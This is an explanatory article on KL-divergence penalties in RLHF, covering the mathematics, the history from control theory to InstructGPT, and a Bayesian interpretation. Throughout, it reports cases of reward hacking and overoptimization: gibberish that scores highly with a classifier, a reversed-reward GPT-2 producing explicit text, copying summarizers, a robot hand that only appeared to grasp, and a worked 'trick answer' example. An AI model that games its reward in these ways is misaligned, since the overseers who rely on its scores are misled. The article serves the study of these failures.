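# KL regularization toward a reference policy in reward model optimization

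## Reward models, overoptimization and KL divergence

KL regularization toward a reference policy is a technique for keeping a language model close to an earlier version of itself during reinforcement learning. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people would rate highly. Because people cannot rate millions of responses, a second model, the reward model, predicts their ratings, and the language model trains against those predictions. The predictions are imperfect, and a language model that trains on them for long enough tends to produce responses that score well but aren't good. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows with the KL divergence, a measure from information theory of how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. Most RLHF implementations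 included such a penalty as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

### From a pretrained model to a reward model

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next, and it writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model amounts to a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy, and π denotes the policy in training.

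Pretraining sets the model's probabilities by training it to predict the next token over a huge body of internet text. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. When Lambert gave the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

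The recipe for turning a pretrained model into a useful assistant comes largely from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its pretrained model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors ("labelers") and had them write example responses to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 further on examples for about 13,000 prompts, again using next-token prediction. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

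*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a study of summarizing Reddit posts, describes two limitations of training a model to imitate examples. Supervised training does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones. Having people judge the model's own responses reduces both problems, and it is often easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one.

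For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. To turn these into a score, Ouyang and colleagues took the SFT model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and had it output a single number instead, the reward r. They fitted that number with a standard model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

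P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. For each comparison, the training loss is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores that response 1 point lower, so training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect these probabilities or the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

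Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model in place of a person. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the complete response, and the training algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This stage needs prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) but no further human labels. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

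### Why the score is only a proxy

Training raises the reward model's score, but developers want good responses, so the score is a proxy reward for true quality. True quality means human judgment or, in simulated studies, the score of a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for the human. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the gold model for language-model RLHF at some scale because enough reliable human labels would have cost too much.

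Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. On responses like those in its training data, the reward model therefore predicts one labeler's preference about as well as another labeler's preference does.

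A reward model may be unreliable on responses that differ from those in its training data. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model involved responses from supervised policies, with some from policies at a later stage of training. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, which can mean responses unlike any that a labeler compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, although beyond some length the extra text adds nothing. They report having seen this happen, with trained policies writing very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

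Under Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Overoptimization is an example of this in training against a reward model, where proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can score well even on prompts it wasn't trained on, because it has become better at producing what the reward model scores highly. Its true quality still falls because that score is an imperfect measure of quality.

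Even a reward model that matched its labelers perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, and labelers can be wrong about what they are looking at. Gao and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand trained on human judgments learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Studies that treat a gold reward model as the truth cannot detect such errors. They measure how far the reward model departs from its labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people actually need.

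### KL divergence in two directions

If the reward model is dependable near the responses it was fitted on and less so further away, it makes sense to measure how far the policy has gone. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this for any two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x, weighted by P's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance".

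A case with two outcomes shows how much it matters. Say that for some prompt only two responses are possible, a plain answer and a flattering one. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen earlier model, and it gives the plain answer 90% of the time. After some training, π gives each answer half the time. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

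The two numbers differ, though not wildly. They come apart completely when one of the policies rules an answer out.

| Reference: plain / flattering | Policy: plain / flattering | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 90% / 10% | 100% / 0% | 0.105 | infinite |
| 90% / 10% | 0% / 100% | 2.303 | infinite |
| 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% | infinite | 0.693 |

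KL(π‖π_ref) stays small when the policy drops something the reference does, and becomes infinite when the policy does something the reference never does. KL(π_ref‖π) behaves the opposite way. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10*, a set of slides from his course, that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already minimises a divergence of the second kind. Its loss equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the example responses to the model, so the SFT model has to leave some probability on everything its examples contain.

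The penalty in reinforcement learning uses KL(π‖π_ref), often called the reverse KL, partly because it is easy to estimate. Computing it exactly would require summing over all possible responses, which is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^225 different texts of 48 tokens, the length of a short summary. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes the usual alternative, which is to draw samples from the distribution on the left and average the log-ratio over them. For KL(π‖π_ref), those samples are the policy's own responses, which training generates anyway. The only extra work is to run the reference model over the same text to get the probabilities it assigns. The log-ratio for a single response is negative when the reference model gives it a higher probability than the policy does, but the expected value over the policy's responses is never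 negative.

The practical reason is not decisive alone, since developers could also collect and store responses from the reference model. But those responses would contain few or no examples of any odd new behaviour the policy had picked up, which is where the reward model is least reliable. KL(π‖π_ref) becomes infinite if the policy ever produces a response to which the reference gives zero probability. In practice, the final step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so the penalty is large but finite. If the policy always produced a response that the reference would produce one time in a billion, the divergence would be 20.7 nats.

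### The penalised objective

Put together, the quantity that training maximises is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the policy π's response to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E stands for the average over prompts and responses. The developers choose the coefficient β, which is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence. If β is zero, training maximizes the score alone, while a very large β keeps the policy very close to the reference. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the same objective for a single response, as r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to response y after prompt x. Ouyang and colleagues kept that form for InstructGPT, with the SFT model as the reference.

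In the two-answer example, suppose the reward model scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. Moving from 10% flattery to 50% then raises the average reward by 0.4. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the 0.511 nats of divergence is only 0.05, so the move is worthwhile. At β = 1, the penalty is 0.51, which exceeds the gain, so staying at 10% is better. The best mixture for any given β has an exact formula, which tilts the reference's probabilities toward high-reward responses. The penalty does not depend on which responses are good, so the divergence would be the same 0.511 nats if the second answer were a real improvement instead of flattery. The penalty limits how much the policy may change for a given gain in score, and it is useful to the extent that the score becomes less trustworthy farther from the reference.

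### What PPO does, and which policy it compares with

Early RLHF systems maximised reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed for simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The current policy first writes a batch of responses and receives a reward for each, while a second network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect at each token. The difference between the reward obtained and the reward expected is the advantage. PPO then takes several small training steps on that batch, making tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so. The batch becomes less representative of the policy as these steps change it, so PPO tracks the ratio between each token's new probability and its old one. Once the ratio has moved in the helpful direction past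 a set margin, typically 20%, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. After these steps, the updated policy becomes the new "old" policy and writes the next batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with the 20% margin and −0.39 with no limit.

PPO's clipping limits how much the policy changes in each batch, and it is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. But the ratio it clips compares the policy with its version from one batch earlier, so the reference point moves during training. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of 20 batches ends up 38 times as probable without ever passing the clipping margin. Gao and colleagues note that a well-tuned PPO does indirectly slow the drift from the initial policy, but in their runs without a KL penalty, the divergence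 from that policy kept growing, roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

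## Why the penalty was introduced and how it became the default

The penalised objective is older than RLHF. It comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system toward a goal efficiently, where KL divergence measured how much a controller steered the system. It was not originally a safeguard against a bad reward.

### KL control

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considers a system that moves at random among a fixed set of states with known probabilities. A controller can change those probabilities, at a cost per step equal to the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones. Todorov explained this cost as a system of payments. Before each step, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, equal to log(new probability / old probability), and then pays the price of the state that occurs. If a state has become less likely, its price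 is negative and the controller collects money when it occurs. In the earlier example of a plain and a flattering answer, raising flattery from 10% to 50% means paying 1.61 when the flattering answer appears and collecting 0.59 when the plain one does, which averages to the same 0.511 nats. The controller cannot make a step possible if its original probability was zero.

Todorov chose this cost because it made the mathematics easier. Finding the best control normally requires a search over the available actions at every state. With a KL cost, the best probabilities have an exact formula and the central equation of the theory becomes linear. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, then wrote the cost of a whole path through the states as a KL divergence plus the path's expected costs. This is the RLHF objective with its sign reversed. They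 showed that minimising this cost amounts to calculating a probability distribution, and tried the method on stacking blocks into towers. Both papers take the costs as given and correct.

### Tuning a music model without losing the music

Machine learning researchers began to doubt their rewards when they started writing them for things like music. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a small neural network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. The network's own melodies wandered, and 63.3% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated stretches. The paper aimed to correct this with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on rules from a textbook of melodic composition: stay in key, start on the tonic, resolve large leaps, bring motifs back, and don't keep repeating one note. It described these rules as an incomplete measure of a good melody. A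 network that followed them perfectly could still write bad music, so the method also aimed to preserve what the network had learned from real songs.

They kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network as the reference and trained another copy to maximise

E[r] / c − KL(π‖π_ref)

Multiplying every term by c gives the RLHF objective, with c as β. The team set c to 0.5 because they found the resulting melodies more pleasing than those from a higher value, which stayed closer to the pretrained network.

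Excessive repetition fell from 63.3% of notes to 0.03% or less under all three training algorithms tested, and the share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 5.9% to between 69% and 76%. Each excessively repeated note carried a penalty of 100 points. At c = 0.5, that is equivalent to 200 nats of KL divergence, probably far more than the divergence needed to avoid the repetition. The rule rewarding a single highest or lowest note in a melody gave only 3 points, and the networks improved little on it.

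The team also trained a network on the rules alone, with no pull toward the pretrained one. The pretrained network gave that network's notes a probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 choices at each step. By this measure, the rules-only network had kept nothing from the songs. Listeners then compared pairs of melodies, giving 192 ratings, and preferred those from all three networks tuned with a penalty to those from the pretrained one. They did not hear the rules-only network, so their ratings support tuning with a penalty over no tuning, and the evidence against tuning without a penalty is the probability measurement.

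The comparison between the three algorithms is informative about what the penalty consists of. Subtracting KL(π‖π_ref) from the reward is the same as adding two averages over the policy's own outputs:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π_ref] + E[−log π]

The first average is high when the reference assigns high probability to the policy's outputs. The second is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many outputs. One of the three algorithms used only the first average. Listeners did not rate its melodies significantly differently from those of the best algorithm that used both.

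A second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, revealed a weakness. Jaques and colleagues noticed that a network could score well by writing the single character for nitrogen, or an unrealistically long chain of carbon atoms. They blocked both shortcuts by deducting reward for strings that were shorter, or had more consecutive carbons, than any in the training data. The tuned network still tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules. Tuning raised the share of valid molecules from 30.3% to 35.8%, but lowered the average on a standard score of drug-likeness from 0.678 to 0.417. Part of their explanation is that the pretrained network already assigned carbon a high probability. A penalty for leaving the reference does little to discourage a shortcut that the reference is already likely to produce.

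### Learning from stored conversations

Three years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) applied the same objective to chatbots, for a partly different reason. The goal was to improve a chatbot using only a stored log of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier bots, so that nobody had to talk to a half-trained system.

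The method started from Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow each possible next word and favours the word with the highest estimate. The estimates contain errors, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If all 20,000 words in the vocabulary were equally good, the highest estimate would simply belong to the word with the largest error in its favour. A system that talks to people during training can try that word, get a disappointing response and correct the estimate, but a system that learns from a log of past conversations cannot. Its errors are also worst for words that rarely appear in the log. Penalising divergence from a model pretrained on real conversations steers the policy away from those words.

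The reward also caused problems. The team built it from signs of user enjoyment, such as positive sentiment, long replies and laughter (counted as "ha"s), and added a bonus for asking questions. Without a penalty, the chatbot learned to ask a question in every turn and fill each reply to the 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

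Ninety paid participants chatted with the bots and rated them on five 7-point scales, including fluency and empathy. The three versions without KL control averaged between 10.6 and 11.9 points out of 35, and the three with it averaged between 14.0 and 14.7. The difference was statistically significant, though all the scores are low. The lowest total went to a version without KL control that was meant to stay near the pretrained model in another way, by sampling candidate words from it and picking the one with the highest estimated reward.

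Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that they also tested the pretrained model without reinforcement learning. The penalised chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than this model did, but they did not get better quality ratings. So the penalty prevented most of the damage that reinforcement learning would have done, but the training as a whole did not improve the conversations. The team thought this was because their rewards left out much of what makes a conversation good.

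### Human preferences and GPT-2

Later that year, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) combined this penalty with a large pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and a reward model fitted to human choices. This combination is the direct ancestor of current RLHF. The paper credited both the music and the dialogue work for the penalty. It tested the method on four tasks: continuing a passage from a novel in a happy style, continuing one in a vividly descriptive style, summarizing news articles, and summarizing Reddit posts.

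For each prompt, labelers saw four responses and picked the best. The team fitted a reward model to about 5,000 of these choices for each style task and up to 60,000 for each summarization task, then rescaled its scores so that responses from the reference policy had mean 0 and variance 1. They trained the policy π with PPO on two million responses, using the same penalised reward as later RLHF systems, r − β log(π/ρ), where ρ is the reference policy. They fixed β at 0.1 (news) and 0.03 (Reddit) for summarization, and for the style tasks they adjusted it during training to reach a chosen KL divergence from ρ.

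"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gave three reasons for adding the KL penalty. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy from producing the same thing every time. It also keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. The third reason applied only to the style tasks, where the penalty was part of the task definition. Labelers judged style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. For example, the instructions for the happy continuations asked for the most positive text and did not mention whether it made sense.

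Labelers preferred the tuned model's continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness.

### Gibberish that scores well

The same paper contains the best-known demonstration of what happens without the penalty. For this experiment the team replaced the labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which estimates how likely a text is to be a positive review. They trained one policy to maximise the classifier's score with no penalty at all. For three different opening passages from novels, with two attempts at each, they printed what it wrote. All six continuations were the same:

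> ! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!

The classifier gave this policy's output an average score of about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

Another policy, trained with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, scored just as high. Its output varied from one sample to the next but was still nonsense, with fragments like "Love this ride instantly tightly". Entropy rewards variety, and there are far more ways to vary nonsense than to vary good prose. Of the two averages that make up the penalty, the one that keeps text readable is therefore E[log π_ref], which favors text that is likely under the reference policy. This agrees with the music experiment, where dropping the entropy half made no clear difference to listeners.

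The classifier in this demonstration was trained on product reviews, with no strings of random adverbs labeled as bad. A reward model trained on human choices between continuations might score gibberish differently. The printed samples also all come from a penalty of zero, so they are little evidence of how large the penalty needs to be.

### Fluent and as bad as possible

A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code showed the KL penalty's effect on fluency separately from the reward's effect on quality. The bug, introduced while they were reorganising the code, reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy toward the responses that labelers would like least. They note that a reversed reward usually leads to incoherent text, presumably because the reversal also rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. But this bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty as well, and the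 two reversals cancelled out for that term. Training therefore drove the policy toward low scores while the penalty still kept its text natural.

The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, but the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested letting labelers halt a run when they see such text, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production.

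The penalty worked as designed throughout. It kept the text grammatical and coherent, but the text was, in the authors' words, "maximally bad output." If the penalty had failed too, the result would have been harmless gibberish. A policy that stays close to a model of ordinary writing can still produce any of the bad things people ordinarily write, and the reward determines which ones it produces.

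The summarization tasks led to a milder version of the same problem, with no bug involved. Labelers preferred the tuned model's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, and its news summaries 84% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries whole from the source text. OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), says the researchers disagreed with the labelers and thought the human summaries conveyed the overall message better. It attributes the labelers' preference to their working fast and settling on whichever summary copied. Copying at least kept most of the summaries accurate. In a small check by the researchers, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for the untuned model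 on each dataset. Copied sentences are fluent and on topic, so a penalty meant to preserve coherence would probably do little to discourage them.

### Three reasons become one

Several of the same researchers used the penalty again in the 2020 Reddit summarization study. Stiennon and colleagues used larger models (1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters), set β to 0.05 in both main runs, and measured divergence from an SFT model instead of a pretrained one. They cited the dialogue study as the precedent. They kept two of the three reasons for the GPT-2 penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. The third reason, coherence, was less relevant because labelers now judged the whole summary. The team also supervised the labelers much more closely because of the earlier problem with copied sentences.

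Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only with supervised learning. But that comparison tests the whole procedure, including the reward model and the better labels, so it does not isolate the contribution of the KL term.

By the time of InstructGPT in 2022, only one reason for the penalty remained. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they added it at each token to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model. Even with the penalty, their policies became worse at some standard language tasks, so they added a term to the objective that rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. The name InstructGPT refers by default to the models trained with both terms. The KL penalty may not have prevented the decline because it averages over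 responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it constrains the policy only indirectly on other kinds of text.

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used KL divergence to measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of that divergence. They addressed the problem of an outdated reward model more directly, by collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model and the policy about once a week. Comparing algorithms at equal divergence has since become common practice, according to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), which credits the dialogue study with the idea of regularizing toward a copy of the initial model.

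After 2022 the penalty spread along with the InstructGPT recipe. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on an open-source training framework, gives InstructGPT's reason for the penalty in nearly the same words. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise justifies it by the risk that the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Lambert observes that the penalty has stayed in use while many other regularization methods have lasted only one generation of models.

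The reason that survived had less direct evidence than another. By 2022, researchers had good grounds to think that the penalty keeps text coherent. This was clear in the GPT-2 samples, and human ratings of dialogue supported it, although both experiments used cruder rewards than a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The entropy argument had weaker support. An entropy bonus alone had failed on GPT-2, and leaving out the entropy half of the penalty had made no audible difference in music, but neither experiment measured whether the full penalty stops a language model from repeating itself.

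The claim that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is valid began as a reasonable assumption. The high-scoring gibberish is an extreme example of what can go wrong outside that range. Showing that the penalty helps in practice also requires evidence that scores become less reliable as divergence grows, even while the text still reads well, and that the penalty leads to better responses than shorter training would. Stiennon and colleagues tested the first point by training policies at a range of values of β and asking labelers to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse as optimization went further. The experiment did not compare the penalty with stopping early, because the policies differed in the strength of the penalty.

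## The penalty read as Bayesian updating

Stiennon and colleagues had to train a separate policy for each value of β to see the result. For any reference policy, reward and β, exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective, and in principle a formula gives that policy without training. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard way in statistics to revise a belief when evidence arrives, and some researchers regard this similarity as the real justification for the penalty.

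### The best policy for a given β

Take a single prompt and let y stand for any possible response to it. With both averages written out as sums over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Taking −β outside a single sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the last two terms combine into one:

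J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a policy, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns it into one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the product with Z × π*(y) leaves a KL divergence inside the sum and a constant outside it:

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

Z depends only on the reference, the reward and β, so training the policy cannot change it. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), which is zero only when π equals π*. KL(π‖π*) measures how far the policy is from its target, whereas the penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), measures how far it has moved from its starting point. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give this derivation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and add that the gradients of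 J(π) and KL(π‖π*) differ only by the factor −β.

Exponential tilting turns π_ref into π*. In the earlier example, the flattering answer has a reference probability of 10% and scores 1 point higher than the plain one. At β = 1, the plain answer has weight 0.9 and the flattering answer has weight 0.1 × e ≈ 0.272, so the best policy gives the flattering answer 23% of the time. At β = 0.1, the flattering answer's weight rises to 0.1 × e^10 ≈ 2,203, and the best policy gives it 99.96% of the time.

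For any two responses a and b, Z cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Only differences in reward matter, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model has no effect. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

In Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its probability before (the prior) times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret π* this way. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior.

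The Bayesian reading is exact in one of their examples, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A text with a 50% chance of being inoffensive loses half its probability relative to one that is certainly inoffensive. Z is the probability that a random text from the reference model is inoffensive.

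Most rewards are not log-probabilities. To cover them, Korbak and colleagues borrow a device from control as inference. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step of a decision problem, which is "yes" if the step was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(r). Choosing good actions then becomes a matter of inferring which actions were probably taken, given that every step was optimal. This inference weights each sequence of actions by its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward. Levine connects this to the control theory of Todorov and Kappen. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, the reward can never be positive. Any rewards that have a maximum can meet this condition, since subtracting the maximum from all of them leaves π* unchanged.

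Calculating π* directly would require Z, a sum over every possible response. Statisticians often have a posterior that they cannot compute, and one remedy is variational inference, which searches a family of tractable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. In RLHF, the family is every distribution the language model can represent, and the search is done by reinforcement learning. Dividing the equation for J(π) by β shows that J(π)/β equals log Z minus KL(π‖π*), so it can never exceed log Z. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) also describes PPO-style training as a search that targets the tilted distribution by minimizing this KL divergence.

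Variational inference is only one way to sample from a posterior. Another, which needs no training, is to draw a text from the reference model and redraw whenever it is unacceptable. Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of the Bayesian view as separating the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A bad result can come from a badly chosen target or from training that fails to reach a good one, and the two problems have different remedies.

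### Distribution collapse

In the same paper, Korbak and colleagues argue that maximising reward without a penalty is the wrong goal for a language model, even when the reward is right. With β = 0, the objective is Σ π(y) r(y). Moving probability from any response to a higher-scoring one raises this sum, so the best policy gives the top-scoring response a probability of 1. If several responses tie for the top score, the policy can divide the probability among them in any way. They call this concentration on the top-scoring responses distribution collapse.

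An unpenalised policy that maximises reward always gives the highest-scoring answer, however small the gap. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a question with two answers, where 51% of labelers prefer one and 49% the other. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly scores the first answer only 0.04 points higher, but the unpenalised policy still gives that answer every time.

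Korbak and colleagues stress that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent collapse, because the collapsed policy is the correct solution to the problem as posed. They cite signs of collapse, such as repetition and loss of variety, in translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code generation. Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalised GPT-2 policy is an extreme case, although its reward was far from perfect.

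Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that a person who wants one translation may care only about the best one, but they reply that a model which keeps a full distribution also gives a measure of its own uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. A critic can accept both points and still object that choosing at random is rarely the best way to act. If a user wants ten different poems, a developer could reward variety directly instead of getting it indirectly by keeping the model close to web text. The disagreement is partly about what a language model is for. If it is a decision-maker, collapse onto the truly best action is success, and the penalty is useful only while rewards are flawed. The distribution has value of its own if the model is meant to represent what people write and know.

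A penalty with a small β also protects variety much less than the argument suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, a value they call common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equally likely responses more than 10^43 times as probable under π*, so the target itself has collapsed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, and a KL penalty counters that pressure only if its strength is right. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their reward. The KL term then only has to keep the policy near the reference.

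Penalised training with a tiny β matches a target distribution that is nearly a single response, so matching a distribution preserves variety only if the target is itself varied. This complicates another of Korbak and colleagues' arguments. They observe that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, does about as well as RLHF. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution.

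### A worked example with a wrong reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy usually gives a dull answer, fairly often gives a good one, and one time in 1,000 gives a trick answer, which is harmful but which the reward model wrongly scores highly.

| | Dull | Good | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
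| True quality | 0 | 1 | −3 |

The reward model's scores are correct for the first two and off by 6 points for the third. The formula for π* gives the following policies.

| β | Dull | Good | Trick | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | KL(π*‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 45.7% | 53.0% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
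| 0.5 | 21.1% | 66.7% | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 9.1% | 90.5% | 2.81 | −2.63 | 6.04 |

Proxy reward rises at every step. True quality peaks at about 0.51, near β = 0.77, returns to its starting value at β = 0.5 and then falls sharply. At first, a smaller β mostly moves probability from dull answers to good ones. But the trick answer's weight grows as exp(3/β) and the good answer's as exp(1/β), so the trick answer overtakes the good answer at β = 0.35, despite its 299-to-1 disadvantage under the reference.

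Filtering can also produce the last row, without any training. Someone could draw answers from the reference, keep every trick answer, and keep good ones with probability e^−8 and dull ones with probability e^−12. They would keep about one draw in 900, and nine in ten of the kept answers would be trick answers.

Every row is the exact posterior for its β, so none of these results come from a failure of optimisation. The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence of how common trick answers are, but they show that a policy can be the correct Bayesian update on a reward and still be far worse than the model it started from. The update is a good idea only if the reference is a sensible prior, exp(r/β) is the right weight for the evidence, and training reaches the posterior.

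### The reference as a prior

A prior should express what someone believed before seeing the evidence. The reference policy's probabilities are how often a model trained on certain texts would write a response, not how likely the response is to be good. The difference is harmless in the example of inoffensive text, because the aim there is to pick out the inoffensive part of what the reference would have written anyway. But if the aim is to find the best response, a common mistake gets a higher prior than a rare insight.

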